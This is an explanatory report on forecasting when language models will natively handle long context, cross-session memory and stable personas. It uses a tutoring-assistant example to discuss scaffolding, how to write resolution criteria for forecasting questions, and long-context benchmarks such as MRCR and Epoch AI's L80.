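# Forecasting when general language models will have long context, lasting memory and stable personas

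## The three abilities and the software that stands in for them

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains it on a large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The weights normally don't change after release. People now use general models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, to write code, answer customers and tutor students. Much of that work requires three abilities that the model alone has only in part: using a very long history, carrying information from one session to the next, and staying in one character throughout. Developers add extra software to make up the difference. The people who pay for that software want to know when, if ever, general models will do these things well enough to make it unnecessary.

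### What happens when a model answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts the 75,000 words of the first Harry Potter novel as about 100,000 tokens, so a token is roughly three quarters of an English word.

The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) explains how this works. For every token it processes, the model computes keys and values. A key works a bit like the label on a folder and a value like the contents. To work out the next token, the model compares its current position with all the earlier keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each token adds an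 entry, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and every later step reads all of it. Newer designs shrink the entries, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, one text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes of cache.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens that its provider says it can accept at once. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* counts input, output and the reasoning tokens that some models write before they answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text the model trained on, and gives 1 million tokens for all the company's recent models (models of 2022 took a few thousand). Everything in a request counts toward the limit, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. If the input alone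 is too long, the API (the interface through which other programs call the model) returns an error. Even when the text fits, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that practitioners call context rot.

By default, the model keeps nothing after it answers. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says the same about Claude and tells developers to send the full conversation every time. The software makes this look like one continuing conversation by resending the whole transcript, which grows with each turn. Developers can also write Claude's earlier replies in that transcript themselves, and the model will continue from them.

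Providers can store the transcript for the developer. Anthropic's trial version expires five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI's conversation objects can last across sessions and devices for more than a month. But neither this storage nor prompt caching changes the model's weights, and the old text still has to go into the context window. When a developer continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input again. With prompt caching, a provider may keep the KV cache for an opening stretch of text that many requests share, which saves recomputing it, but those tokens still take up the same space in the window.

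### What builders put around the model

The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a harness as the runtime infrastructure that turns a stateless text-completion engine into a stateful agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, cites a broader definition from the engineer Viv Trivedy, that everything other than the model is the harness. A scaffold selects the model's input, stores its notes, runs its tools and restates its instructions. A bespoke scaffold is one that a user builds and maintains for a single application. Users can instead get a ready-made one from the model's provider. Anthropic, for example, sells both direct access to the model and Claude Managed Agents, a ready-made harness that runs on managed infrastructure.

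Retrieval is used when a history is too long or too expensive to send to the model. The software keeps the old text outside the model, usually cut into passages. When a new message arrives, the software searches for relevant passages and pastes the best few into the prompt. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps by comparing it to a shopping list, which replaces the hard problem of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Retrieval likewise lets a model recognise information in its prompt instead of having to recall it. But if the search misses the right passage, the model has no sign that the passage exists.

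When a single conversation is about to overflow the context window, compaction software replaces the long history with a shorter summary so the work can continue. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide Anthropic publishes for developers, calls the method lossy by design and warns that a summary can drop a detail whose importance only shows later. Anthropic and OpenAI both now run compaction on their own servers. In OpenAI's version, the developer sets a threshold in tokens, and once the conversation crosses it, the server replaces the earlier material with an encrypted item. People cannot read that item, so a developer who wants to know what survived has to question the model.

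A note store carries information past the end of a session. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model writes files in a directory and reads them back later, though the developer's application has to perform the file operations and keep the files. One example is a research assistant that reads eight review documents on ageing in different organisms, about 329,000 tokens in total. If the first session establishes that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, the second should be able to build on that finding, but without notes it has to start over. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, its programming tool. Each session starts with a fresh context window, into which the tool loads the user's instruction files and notes the model wrote earlier.

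The last component handles the persona, the character that a builder assigns to the model, along with its facts and rules. The persona normally goes in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Opper, a software vendor, advises developers to write it once and keep it short, because models tend to ignore long ones. Builders who doubt that stating the persona once is enough can have their software repeat it as the conversation grows. Recent Claude models accept a new system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original. Anthropic intends this for instructions that only become relevant later, but it works equally well for reminders of the persona.

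### A tutor with three removable parts

Suppose a small company builds a tutoring assistant on top of a general model. A pupil and the tutor exchange about 6,000 tokens per session, which is about 4,500 words, or 36 minutes of talk at 125 words a minute, the speaking rate Epoch AI uses in its estimates. After a year of 200 sessions, the history is 1.2 million tokens long, twelve times the length of the first Harry Potter book.

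The company has written three custom parts: a retriever that searches past sessions, a store that holds a profile of the pupil, and a routine that restates the tutor's character every 20 turns. By the start of session 121, there are 720,000 tokens of history. The pupil asks why three eighths is less than a half. The retriever finds the passage from some weeks back where the tutor and pupil used pizza slices to compare fractions, and adds it to the prompt. The profile store adds that the pupil mixes up numerators and denominators and has an exam in June. The persona routine adds that the tutor is patient and never gives an answer before the pupil has tried.

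| Ability | What the model would have to do unaided | Part of the tutor it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Use the whole history as a single input | The retriever over past sessions |
| Lasting memory | Keep and use what it has learned about the pupil from one session to the next | The learner-profile store |
| Stable persona | Keep the tutor's character, facts and rules through a long interaction | The routine that restates the character |

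The abilities and the software match less neatly than a table suggests. A model with a long enough window would make the search unnecessary, but something would still have to save the transcripts and send them. The window would also have to hold the whole year's sessions. A window of 1 million tokens, the size Anthropic gives for its recent models, would fill up during the 167th session, or a little sooner once the instructions are counted. A model that could read all the old sessions properly might also work out the pupil's weak spots itself, which would reduce the need for the profile store.

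### Why one ability does not bring the others

A model can process a million tokens without lasting learning, because its weights don't change and the cache is discarded when the session ends. Epoch AI still sees very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, because a large enough window could hold all of that experience. The usual objection is that much of what a worker learns on the job is lost in a text summary. Epoch AI partly accepts this but answers that much larger windows would have room for a far richer record than today's summaries.

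How well a long context window can replace memory depends largely on what it has to hold. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens cover only about half an hour of computer work, at two screenshots a second and 250 tokens a screenshot. The same number holds most of a school year of typed tutoring. Using a long window in place of memory therefore looks fairly reasonable for a tutor but unworkable, at present sizes, for an assistant that learns by watching a screen.

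A stable persona is a separate ability from memory. The tutor could recall every mistake the pupil has made since September and still break its most important rule by giving the answer when asked about three eighths. It could just as easily never lose patience but have no idea whom it is teaching.

*20 posts tagged “long-context”* quotes a January 2025 remark by Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider. Gauthier wrote that above roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, every model seemed to stop obeying its system prompt and to fail to find or copy pieces of code from the context correctly. This is one developer's experience with models that have since been replaced, so it doesn't show how well current models stay in role. It illustrates that finding a fact in a long text and following an instruction at the top of it are different tasks. Since both failures began at about the same length,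 they may share a cause, and progress on long context could then help with personas too. The tutoring company still needs a date for each of its three parts, and those dates could be years apart.

### Who needs a date, and what mistakes cost

Such a forecast is most directly useful to engineers deciding whether to write the profile store this term. Managers who sign contracts for memory software also need it, as does anyone who budgets for maintaining old scaffolding.

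One mistake is to build software that the next model makes redundant. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and that those assumptions become outdated. The company found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so it added context resets to the harness. Osmani had also written code to counter this problem. He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 largely eliminated it, and that the code he had written six months earlier was now "dead code".

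Specialised harnesses have drawbacks beyond the wasted weeks of programming. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that maintaining a collection of them continually uses context and model calls, and that any gains from a harness stay tied to that harness and never reach the model. In the tutor's case, every restatement of the character uses tokens whether or not the model needs the reminder.

The opposite mistake is to wait for an ability that does not come. Osmani describes engineers who see an agent do something dumb, blame the model and decide to "wait for the next version", when often they could have fixed the problem that day with a rule or a small piece of software. If the tutoring company leaves out the profile store because it expects the next model to remember, and that model is a year late, each pupil has 200 sessions with a tutor that has no record of the earlier ones.

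Builders can also remove a part too soon. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), extra structure on short, self-contained problems mainly makes up for gaps in weaker models, but on long programming tasks it lets strong models finish work they could not finish alone. A company that tested a new model for one session without its retriever might see no difference, delete the retriever, and discover only around session 150 that the model needed it. This evidence comes from programming, so applying it to tutoring is a guess. *Harness as a Language* (2026), by contrast, argues that prompting alone can draw out behaviours usually credited to specialised harnesses, including memory, if the basic loop around the model gives it enough freedom to act. If that holds widely, some custom parts are already unnecessary, though the loop itself is still a kind of scaffold.

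Osmani doubts that scaffolding as a whole will disappear, because better models take on harder jobs, which need new support. A forecaster therefore has to name a particular part of the scaffolding and a particular job, and allow for that part becoming unnecessary without any advance in the model. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory layer that the provider supplies, with the memories stored as files. The tutoring company could move its profiles there and delete its own store without any change to the model's weights. Whether that counts as the arrival of lasting memory depends on which mechanisms the forecaster agreed beforehand to count.

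## Writing questions that can be scored

"When will scaffolding be unnecessary?" can't be scored as written, because two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about the answer. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch's guide for users of AI forecasting agents, gives the simpler example of "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean that the robotaxi firm issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and those events could be months apart. The tutoring company might likewise use "unnecessary" to mean that its provider now sells a replacement for the profile store, that pupils do no worse without the store, or that the model's own weights hold what the store used to hold.

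Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true, have to remove ambiguity from the question. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and earn scores for them, includes a check in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The check is whether a real clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitely whether the event had happened.

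Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and even the arbiter was unsure of the verdict. A misaligned question has clear rules but measures the wrong thing. For instance, anyone can look up whether some model advertises a window of 2 million tokens, but that is weak evidence of whether the tutor can work without its retriever. Gil suggests asking several precise questions about different proxies, so the tutoring company will need one question for each ability and one about removing all its custom parts. For each question, it has to choose the ability, threshold, reliability, cost and delay limits, eligible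 models, deadline and who will measure the result.

### The ability, and what counts as native

Memory is the hardest of the three abilities to define, because a system can retain a fact about a pupil from September to June through very different mechanisms. These can be ranked by how close they are to the model itself, with the closest at the top.

| Rung | What carries information between sessions | What the tutoring company maintains |
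|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed weights | Further training on the sessions alters the model | Nothing |
| 2. Memory state inside the architecture | Part of the network holds a state, which the provider saves and reloads | Nothing |
| 3. Trained note-taking with files | The model writes and reads its own notes with ordinary file tools | A plain folder |
| 4. Memory service run by the provider | The provider's software saves, selects and reloads memories | An account and its settings |
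| 5. Bespoke scaffold | The company's own profile store | The whole store |

*2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast about the top rung, that within six months researchers would produce a small model at about GPT-4's level that constantly updated its weights and so had effectively no context limit. The review marks it false. For the second rung, *ATLAS, a transformer-like architecture, can process a context window* describes a trainable memory module that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google built into a network able to process 10 million tokens. The network can handle a very long input, but it would remember a pupil only if someone saved the module's state after each lesson and loaded it before the next. A learned KV cache, which Epoch AI suggests as a denser record than a text summary, would also belong on this rung if it were saved after the session.

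Suppose the tutoring company replaces its profile store with the memory layer in Claude Managed Agents, and in June the tutor can still recall that the pupil mixes up numerators and denominators. The question resolves YES if the forecaster had agreed to count rungs one to four, but NO if only the top two count. Whether the product belongs on rung three is debatable, since the service keeps its memories as files. One way to settle this is to copy the files to an ordinary folder. If the model does as well with them there, the product belongs on rung three.

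Some definitions of continual learning require changes to the model's weights. Epoch AI prefers a definition that allows any mechanism, because it cares mainly about whether models can keep acting on new information. The tutoring company has a similar interest, so it can reasonably set its threshold below rung four. Someone forecasting progress in machine learning research would set it higher.

Questions about the other two abilities also need to specify how much software the model may use. A forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concerned a model playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special fine-tuning and with only a generic scaffold. The scaffold could give no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokemon, a known setup that a judge could inspect. The comparison with a ten-year-old was vaguer. In August 2026 the review noted that Anthropic's Fable model had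 finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, not far from a child's time, but it also compared the computing power of the model with that of the child's brain.

### A length threshold taken from the use

A length threshold is the rate at which the work produces tokens multiplied by the time the model has to cover. Epoch AI's screen recording, at 250 tokens an image, uses 500 tokens a second, so 1 million tokens last only half an hour. Ten million last nearly six hours, and 10 billion last about eight months of continuous recording, or almost 700 eight-hour working days.

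Text and speech use far fewer tokens. Epoch AI imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at talking speed, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the daily total from 90,000 up to 100,000 tokens and estimates about 35 million for a year of 360 days. With 250 working days and no rounding, the same assumptions give 22.5 million.

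The company adds 25% to the tutor's 1.2 million tokens a year to allow for instructions, the model's reasoning and talkative pupils, which gives a threshold of 1.5 million. This threshold applies only to a tutor that works in text. If the tutor also looked at the pupil's screen every ten seconds, a 36-minute lesson would add 216 images, or 54,000 tokens, and the yearly total would be 12 million.

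Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists, among other faults, setting a threshold where little uncertainty remains. A question about the advertised context window alone would have this fault. *Large Context Window AI Models*, on the listing site LM Market Cap, already shows Grok 4.20 at 2 million tokens, which is more than the tutor needs. The important uncertainty is whether a model can use 1.5 million tokens accurately, at a price and speed the company can accept.

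### Reliability, cost and delay

Suppose the tutor draws on old lessons five times in each new one. On average, it would make one mistake per lesson at 80% accuracy and one every four lessons at 95%, which the company decides is tolerable.

Breaking character matters more, and even a small chance of it per lesson adds up over a school year. If the tutor has a 1% chance per lesson of giving an answer before the pupil has tried, its chance of getting through 200 lessons without doing so is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, the failure rate would have to be about one lesson in 1,900. A rate that low is hard to verify, since showing with 95% confidence that the rate is even below 1% takes about 300 lessons without a failure. The company therefore accepts at most three failures in 300 lessons, knowing that a model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 15%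 of the time.

Cost limits matter because a model can have an ability that nobody offers at a usable price. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind chose not to release the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run. In session 121, the tutor's history is 720,000 tokens long. At $5 per million input tokens, sending that history with each message costs $3.60, or $72 for a lesson in which the pupil sends 20 messages, before any discount for cached text.

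Companies also change how they structure prices. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens but charged $10 for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs model releases on his blog, noted in March that Anthropic had dropped the surcharge, while OpenAI's began at 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and Google's at 200,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A limit in dollars per lesson keeps its meaning through such changes, unlike a reference to "standard pricing".

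The question needs a separate limit on delay. The start-up Subquadratic reports in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that its model takes 10.28 seconds to produce the first token for an input of 1 million tokens, and 45 seconds for 4 million. Linear interpolation between the company's figures gives about 12.6 seconds for the tutor's 1.2 million. A pupil might wait that long once, at the start of a lesson, but not before every reply.

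### Eligible models, measurer and deadline

One model can have several context windows at once. In February 2024, Gemini 1.5 had a window of 128,000 tokens for general release, 1 million in a limited preview and 10 million in research (Willison, 2024). Scores can differ too. On MRCR v2, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* reports 83 as a research result and 65.9 as the outside-verified score of a production model. A question's criteria should therefore specify the version customers can use, at the length its host accepts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's Llama 4 models, advises treating context length as a "per-endpoint contract" because different hosts serve the same model at different lengths.

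Published lists of context window sizes conflict. elvex's *AI Model Context Window Comparison 2026* (2026) puts Gemini 3 Pro at 10 million tokens, while LM Market Cap gives 2 million as the largest window among 428 models. A question that relied on "published specifications" could therefore resolve either way.

Naming one authority can also make a question resolve wrongly if that authority doesn't confirm what happened. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile, whose rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department declined to confirm it, so the market resolved NO. Metaculus tells its moderators to ask whether a question is about the named source or about the true answer, and to look for fallback sources if it is about the true answer.

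Tests of memory and persona are also difficult because somebody must run them. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a 300-lesson trial could appear there only if somebody else published the result. If nobody runs the trial, a question can resolve NO regardless of what the models can do. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a superhuman player of the game Angry Birds, where the forecast came to depend on whether any capable team would bother to build one.

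The deadline should be an absolute date with a time zone. The criteria also need to specify whether a success at any time before the deadline is enough or whether the model must still be on sale on that date. Writing all this in advance is laborious. *Systematizing epistemics* quotes the alternative of stating principles and a procedure, then deciding the details as they come up. The company can do some of both by fixing its numbers now and naming an arbiter for cases it did not foresee.

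### The Metaculus question on 5 million tokens

Metaculus question 19528, *When will a large language model with a context window* (2023), leaves several of these choices open. It opened on October 30, 2023 and is due to close in 2050. Forecasters had to give the date on which a model with a window "of at least 5 million tokens" would "be freely accessible to anyone". A copy from February 2025 has 10 forecasters and a median of April 6, 2025, with the middle half of the probability between July 2024 and June 2026. By October 2025, there were 12 forecasters and the median was September 23, 2025.

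That later median had already passed, although the question was still open. The crowd still placed 8.3% probability on dates before January 2, 2024. Some forecasters may have thought the event had happened and Metaculus had yet to record it, but more likely several had not updated for a long time. With so few participants, the medians are weak evidence about the technology.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout on April 5, 2025, one day before the earlier median, with an advertised window of 10 million tokens. The argument for resolving the question YES is that the advertised window was twice the required length and Meta let people download the weights for free.

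The full window was hard to use in practice. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found that the hosts Groq and Fireworks accepted 128,000 tokens and Together 328,000. Meta's sample notebook listed up to 1.4 million on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. *The Llama 4 Herd* adds that Amazon announced 3.5 million for its Bedrock service, and that Meta had trained Scout on texts of only 256,000 tokens and relied on the design to generalise to longer ones. The licence also granted no rights to people and companies based in the European Union, though they could still use products built on the model.

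Scout should not have resolved the question, though the case is close. The licence alone means Scout fails a literal reading of "anyone", and few people could run 5 million tokens on their own hardware. How accurately Scout used long inputs is a separate issue, which the headline doesn't address. Metaculus still had the question open six months after Scout's release, which is consistent with a NO but could also mean that nobody had ruled on it.

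A stronger candidate came later. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that the start-up Refiant released its Protea models on July 8, 2026, with context windows of up to 10 million tokens and no waitlist or approval process. Protea meets the wording if "freely accessible" means open to all. If it means free of charge, the answer depends on Refiant's prices, which the article does not give.

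| Date | Model and claimed window | What the public could use | Reading that would make it a YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5, 10 million | 128,000 tokens, or 1 million in a limited preview | A laboratory has such a model |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, 10 million | Free weights, and early hosts at 128,000 to 328,000 tokens | Most people may download such a model |
| July 2026 | Protea, 10 million | 10 million tokens, without a waitlist | Anyone may sign up for such a model |
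| December 2026 | SubQ Savant, 4 million | 4 million tokens | None |

The possible dates run from February 2024 to some time after December 2026. Whether Metaculus has since resolved the question is uncertain.

### Four specimen questions

The tutoring company's four questions follow the order of Metaculus' *Question template*, with the wording first, then the criteria, and then the fine print, which is the same for all four questions.

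*1. Before January 1, 2029, will a general model accurately use a full school year of lessons as a single input?* This resolves YES if an eligible model receives 1.5 million tokens of lesson transcripts in one request and answers at least 285 of 300 questions correctly. Of these questions, 100 each concern a single lesson, 100 each require facts from three or more lessons, and 100 are about things that never came up, where the correct answer is to say so. A run is disqualified if any software, whoever supplies it, selects or shortens the transcripts before the model reads them.

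*2. Before January 1, 2029, will a general model remember pupils across 20 separate lessons without custom memory software?* This resolves YES if an eligible model teaches 50 simulated pupils for 20 lessons each, with every lesson in a new session, and correctly answers at least 285 of 300 questions about them in the last lesson. A third of the questions concern facts that changed during the lessons, such as an exam that moved from June to May. The company's software may send only the pupil's account number, the tutor's standing instructions and the new messages, but it may also provide an empty folder with ordinary file tools. Rungs one to four count, and the tester publishes which rung the model used. A twin question uses the same test but counts only rungs one and two.

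*3. Before January 1, 2029, will a general model stay in character as a tutor throughout a lesson after reading its instructions once?* The question resolves YES if an eligible model breaks character in at most three of 300 simulated lessons of 40 turns each. A break means giving an answer before the pupil has tried, contradicting a stated fact about the tutor, or insulting the pupil. In every lesson, the pupil asks for the answer outright at least five times. A hundred lessons start with no history, a hundred after 600,000 tokens of earlier lessons, and a hundred after 1.2 million. Two teachers mark the transcripts without knowing which model produced them, and a third settles disagreements.

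*4. Before January 1, 2029, will one general model tutor as well without the retriever, the profile store and the persona routine as with them?* The question resolves YES if an eligible model runs the same 300 lessons with and without all three parts, and its score without them is no more than two points out of 100 below its score with them. Its score without them must also be at least as high as the score of the company's complete tutor on the day forecasting opens. Otherwise, a model that taught badly in both conditions could produce a YES.

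An eligible model is a general-purpose language model that nobody has fine-tuned on the company's lessons. A new customer in the company's country must be able to buy or download it without a waitlist on at least one day before the deadline of December 31, 2028, 23:59 UTC. Model use and any memory service may together cost at most $2 a lesson. The first word must appear within 15 seconds for the opening reply and within five seconds for 95% of later ones. Before forecasting opens, the company names a research group to keep the test lessons secret, test at least one new model every six months and publish the scores. It also names a substitute, which takes over if the first group closes. Whichever group is in charge rules on unforeseen cases and has until March 31, 2029 to finish testing. If neither group has tested an eligible model by then, the question is void.

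The fourth question needs its own probability. Three different models could each satisfy one of the first three questions even if no single model could replace all the parts. The company could also find that its parts added little and delete them, even if every model still fell short of 95%.

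## Measuring how much context a model can use

The first of the tutoring company's four questions depends on a test of 300 questions about 1.5 million tokens of lessons. Nobody has run this test, so a forecaster has to rely on similar published ones. These estimate a model's effective context length, the input length up to which it still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. This length depends heavily on the task, so the same model can have an effective length of a million tokens for finding a sentence but only a few thousand for something harder.

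### Tests of long input, from easy to hard

In the simplest test, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question that only that sentence answers. The tester varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to several models, compares the test to using a search bar. It reports that models find the needle 5 to 15 percentage points less often when it is in the middle of the text.

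This test is weak because the question and the needle often share words, so the model can match them without understanding either. NoLiMa, a test from Adobe Research, removes most of the shared words. In the tutor's case, the question might be "When is the pupil unavailable?" and the needle might be "She swims with her club on Thursdays." With only 32,000 tokens of text, most models scored less than half of their scores on short texts. GPT-4.1, which has a window of 1 million tokens, had an effective length of 16,000. Newer models may do much better, but a high score on the simple test would not show that they do.

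In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the wrong passages look almost the same as the right one. The tester builds a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for similar things several times, then asks the model to reproduce one of the replies. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Searching for "tapirs" finds every candidate, so the model must also keep track of their order.

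MRCR comes in versions with two, four or eight needles, and the number greatly affects scores. A model that found all the poems but lost track of their order would be right about half the time with two needles, and one time in eight with eight. It could therefore score 80% on two needles by knowing the order in only 60% of cases and guessing in the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI claimed almost 100% for GPT-5.2 on four needles at up to 256,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, lists the same model at 77.0% with eight needles on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

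MRCR leaves out a good deal of what the tutor has to do. The requested passage is always in the text, so the model never has to recognise that something did not come up. The model also only has to copy the passage, not combine it with anything else.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine information from different parts of its context. The prompt contains a long list of links between labelled points, and the model has to follow them. In the Parents version, it must name every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder BFS (breadth-first search) version, it starts at one point and works outwards a step at a time, so missing a link early on can make it miss every point beyond that link. Answers are scored using F1, which penalises both omissions and wrong additions. If the correct answer has ten points and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, its F1 is 80.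 Because the labels have no meaning, GraphWalks doesn't test whether a model can judge relevance from meaning, for example by noticing which of a pupil's remarks bear on today's lesson.

Fiction.liveBench comes closer to that, since it tests models with questions about a story they have just read. Its longest texts are 192,000 tokens, enough for 32 of the tutor's 200 lessons. A story's plot also connects its events, while a remark about fractions in October may be unrelated to anything around it.

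Claude Opus 4.7's scores at 1 million tokens, as collected by CodingFleet, vary widely between tests. The model found a single needle 89% of the time and eight different needles 56% of the time, but scored 32.2% on eight-needle MRCR. The first two figures come from the firm Digital Applied and the third from OpenAI, so differences in how they ran the model may explain some of the gap.

### How Epoch AI calculates L80

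L80 is Epoch AI's estimate of the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%. It combines Fiction.liveBench with two-needle MRCR. For each model and each test, Epoch AI fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length:

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀(length)

Here b is the number of percentage points the model loses each time the input becomes ten times longer. Setting accuracy to 80 and solving for length gives

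length at 80% = 10^((a − 80) / b)

L80 is the ordinary average of the two lengths.

Suppose a model scores 90% on stories of 1,000 tokens and loses ten points with each tenfold increase in length, so it falls to 80% at 10,000 tokens. On MRCR it scores 100% at 1,000 tokens and loses points at the same rate, so it falls to 80% at 100,000. Its L80 is the average of those two lengths, 55,000 tokens. At that length it would score about 83% on MRCR but only about 73% on stories. The longer length affects the average more, so a model can have a high L80 while doing poorly on one of the tests.

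Many models also lack a score on one of the two tests. Epoch AI had Fiction.liveBench data for 37 models and MRCR data for 49, but only 30 models had both. For the other 26, it estimated the missing length from the relationship between the two tests, then averaged as before. That relationship is loose, since one length explains only 37% of the variation in the other on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI discards any model with a fitted length below 50 tokens because it considers such a model unable to do the task at all.

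### Why L80 is so noisy

Epoch AI's data end in June 2025 and include four entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with a window of 1 million tokens.

| Entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Release date | L80 in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, version 03-25 | March 25, 2025 | 122,505 |
| Preview, version 03-25 | April 9, 2025 | 13,643 |
| Preview, version 05-06 | May 6, 2025 | 25,747 |
| Preview, version 06-05 | June 5, 2025 | 876,930 |

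The highest value is 64 times the lowest. The first two entries share a version date, which suggests they are the same model or nearly so, yet their values differ by a factor of nine. Google may have changed something between them, but the method alone could produce a gap of that size, because L80 is less precise for models that hold their accuracy better and so have flatter lines. If a model loses only five points with each tenfold increase in length, an error of two points in its measured accuracy multiplies its L80 by 2.5, and an error of five points multiplies it by ten.

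A model's settings also affect its result. Claude Sonnet 4 appears twice in the data, at 2,611 and 13,533 tokens. The label of the higher entry ends in "8k", which probably means the model could use 8,000 tokens for reasoning before it answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have two entries each, and for each model the "8k" value is between four and eight times the other.

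Some values depend on lengths that nobody tested. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an L80 of 876,930 tokens, which is the average of its lengths on MRCR and Fiction.liveBench. Even if the model stayed above 80% on MRCR to the end of its window, its length on Fiction.liveBench would have to be about 750,000 tokens, almost four times the longest text in that benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates are less reliable beyond the longest text tested.

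Llama 4 Scout has the opposite problem. Its advertised window is 10 million tokens, but its L80 is 464. The two lengths behind that figure add up to only 928 tokens, so both are shorter than any input in OpenAI's published MRCR results, where the shortest are 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long. The L80 therefore probably understates how much Scout can read. It does indicate that Scout's accuracy was already below 80% on the shortest MRCR inputs, which is a poor result for a model marketed for its long context.

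Scores may also not fall in a straight line as context grows. OpenAI's eight-needle MRCR results for GPT-5.4, which *Long Context Benchmarks* reproduces, stay fairly high up to 256,000 tokens and then drop sharply.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% |
| 16,000–32,000 | 97.2% |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% |
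| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% |

With each band plotted at its upper end, a line fitted to all eight points falls to 80% at about 86,000 tokens. But the model still scored 86.0% in the band that ends at 128,000, and a line between the two points on either side of 80% puts the crossing near 240,000. A forecaster who fitted a line to only the first six points, which go up to 256,000 tokens, would have put the crossing at about 410,000 and predicted a score of 76% at 1 million, more than double the actual score.

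This is close to what happened with GPT-5.2, whose window ended at 256,000 tokens in OpenAI's tests. Up to that length, it scored within about two points of GPT-5.4, and its curve looked excellent because it ended before the lengths at which scores fall steeply.

For the tutoring company, L80 is useful for spotting a model that can use far less context than its advertised window. It is too noisy to rank good models, and the growth rates that Epoch AI derives from it have very wide ranges. If a raw score exists at the length the company needs, it is a better guide.

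### Scores at 1 million tokens

By 2026 the main laboratories were reporting results on MRCR v2 with eight needles, a much harder test than the version in L80. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, even the best version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% on eight needles only at 8,000 tokens. Meta's *Muse Spark* page lists the same top two length bands as OpenAI: 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

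| Model | Date | Eight-needle MRCR v2 at or near 1 million tokens | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 16.4% | Google |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 26.3% | Google |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by April 2026 | 32.2% | OpenAI |
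| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 74.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | OpenAI |

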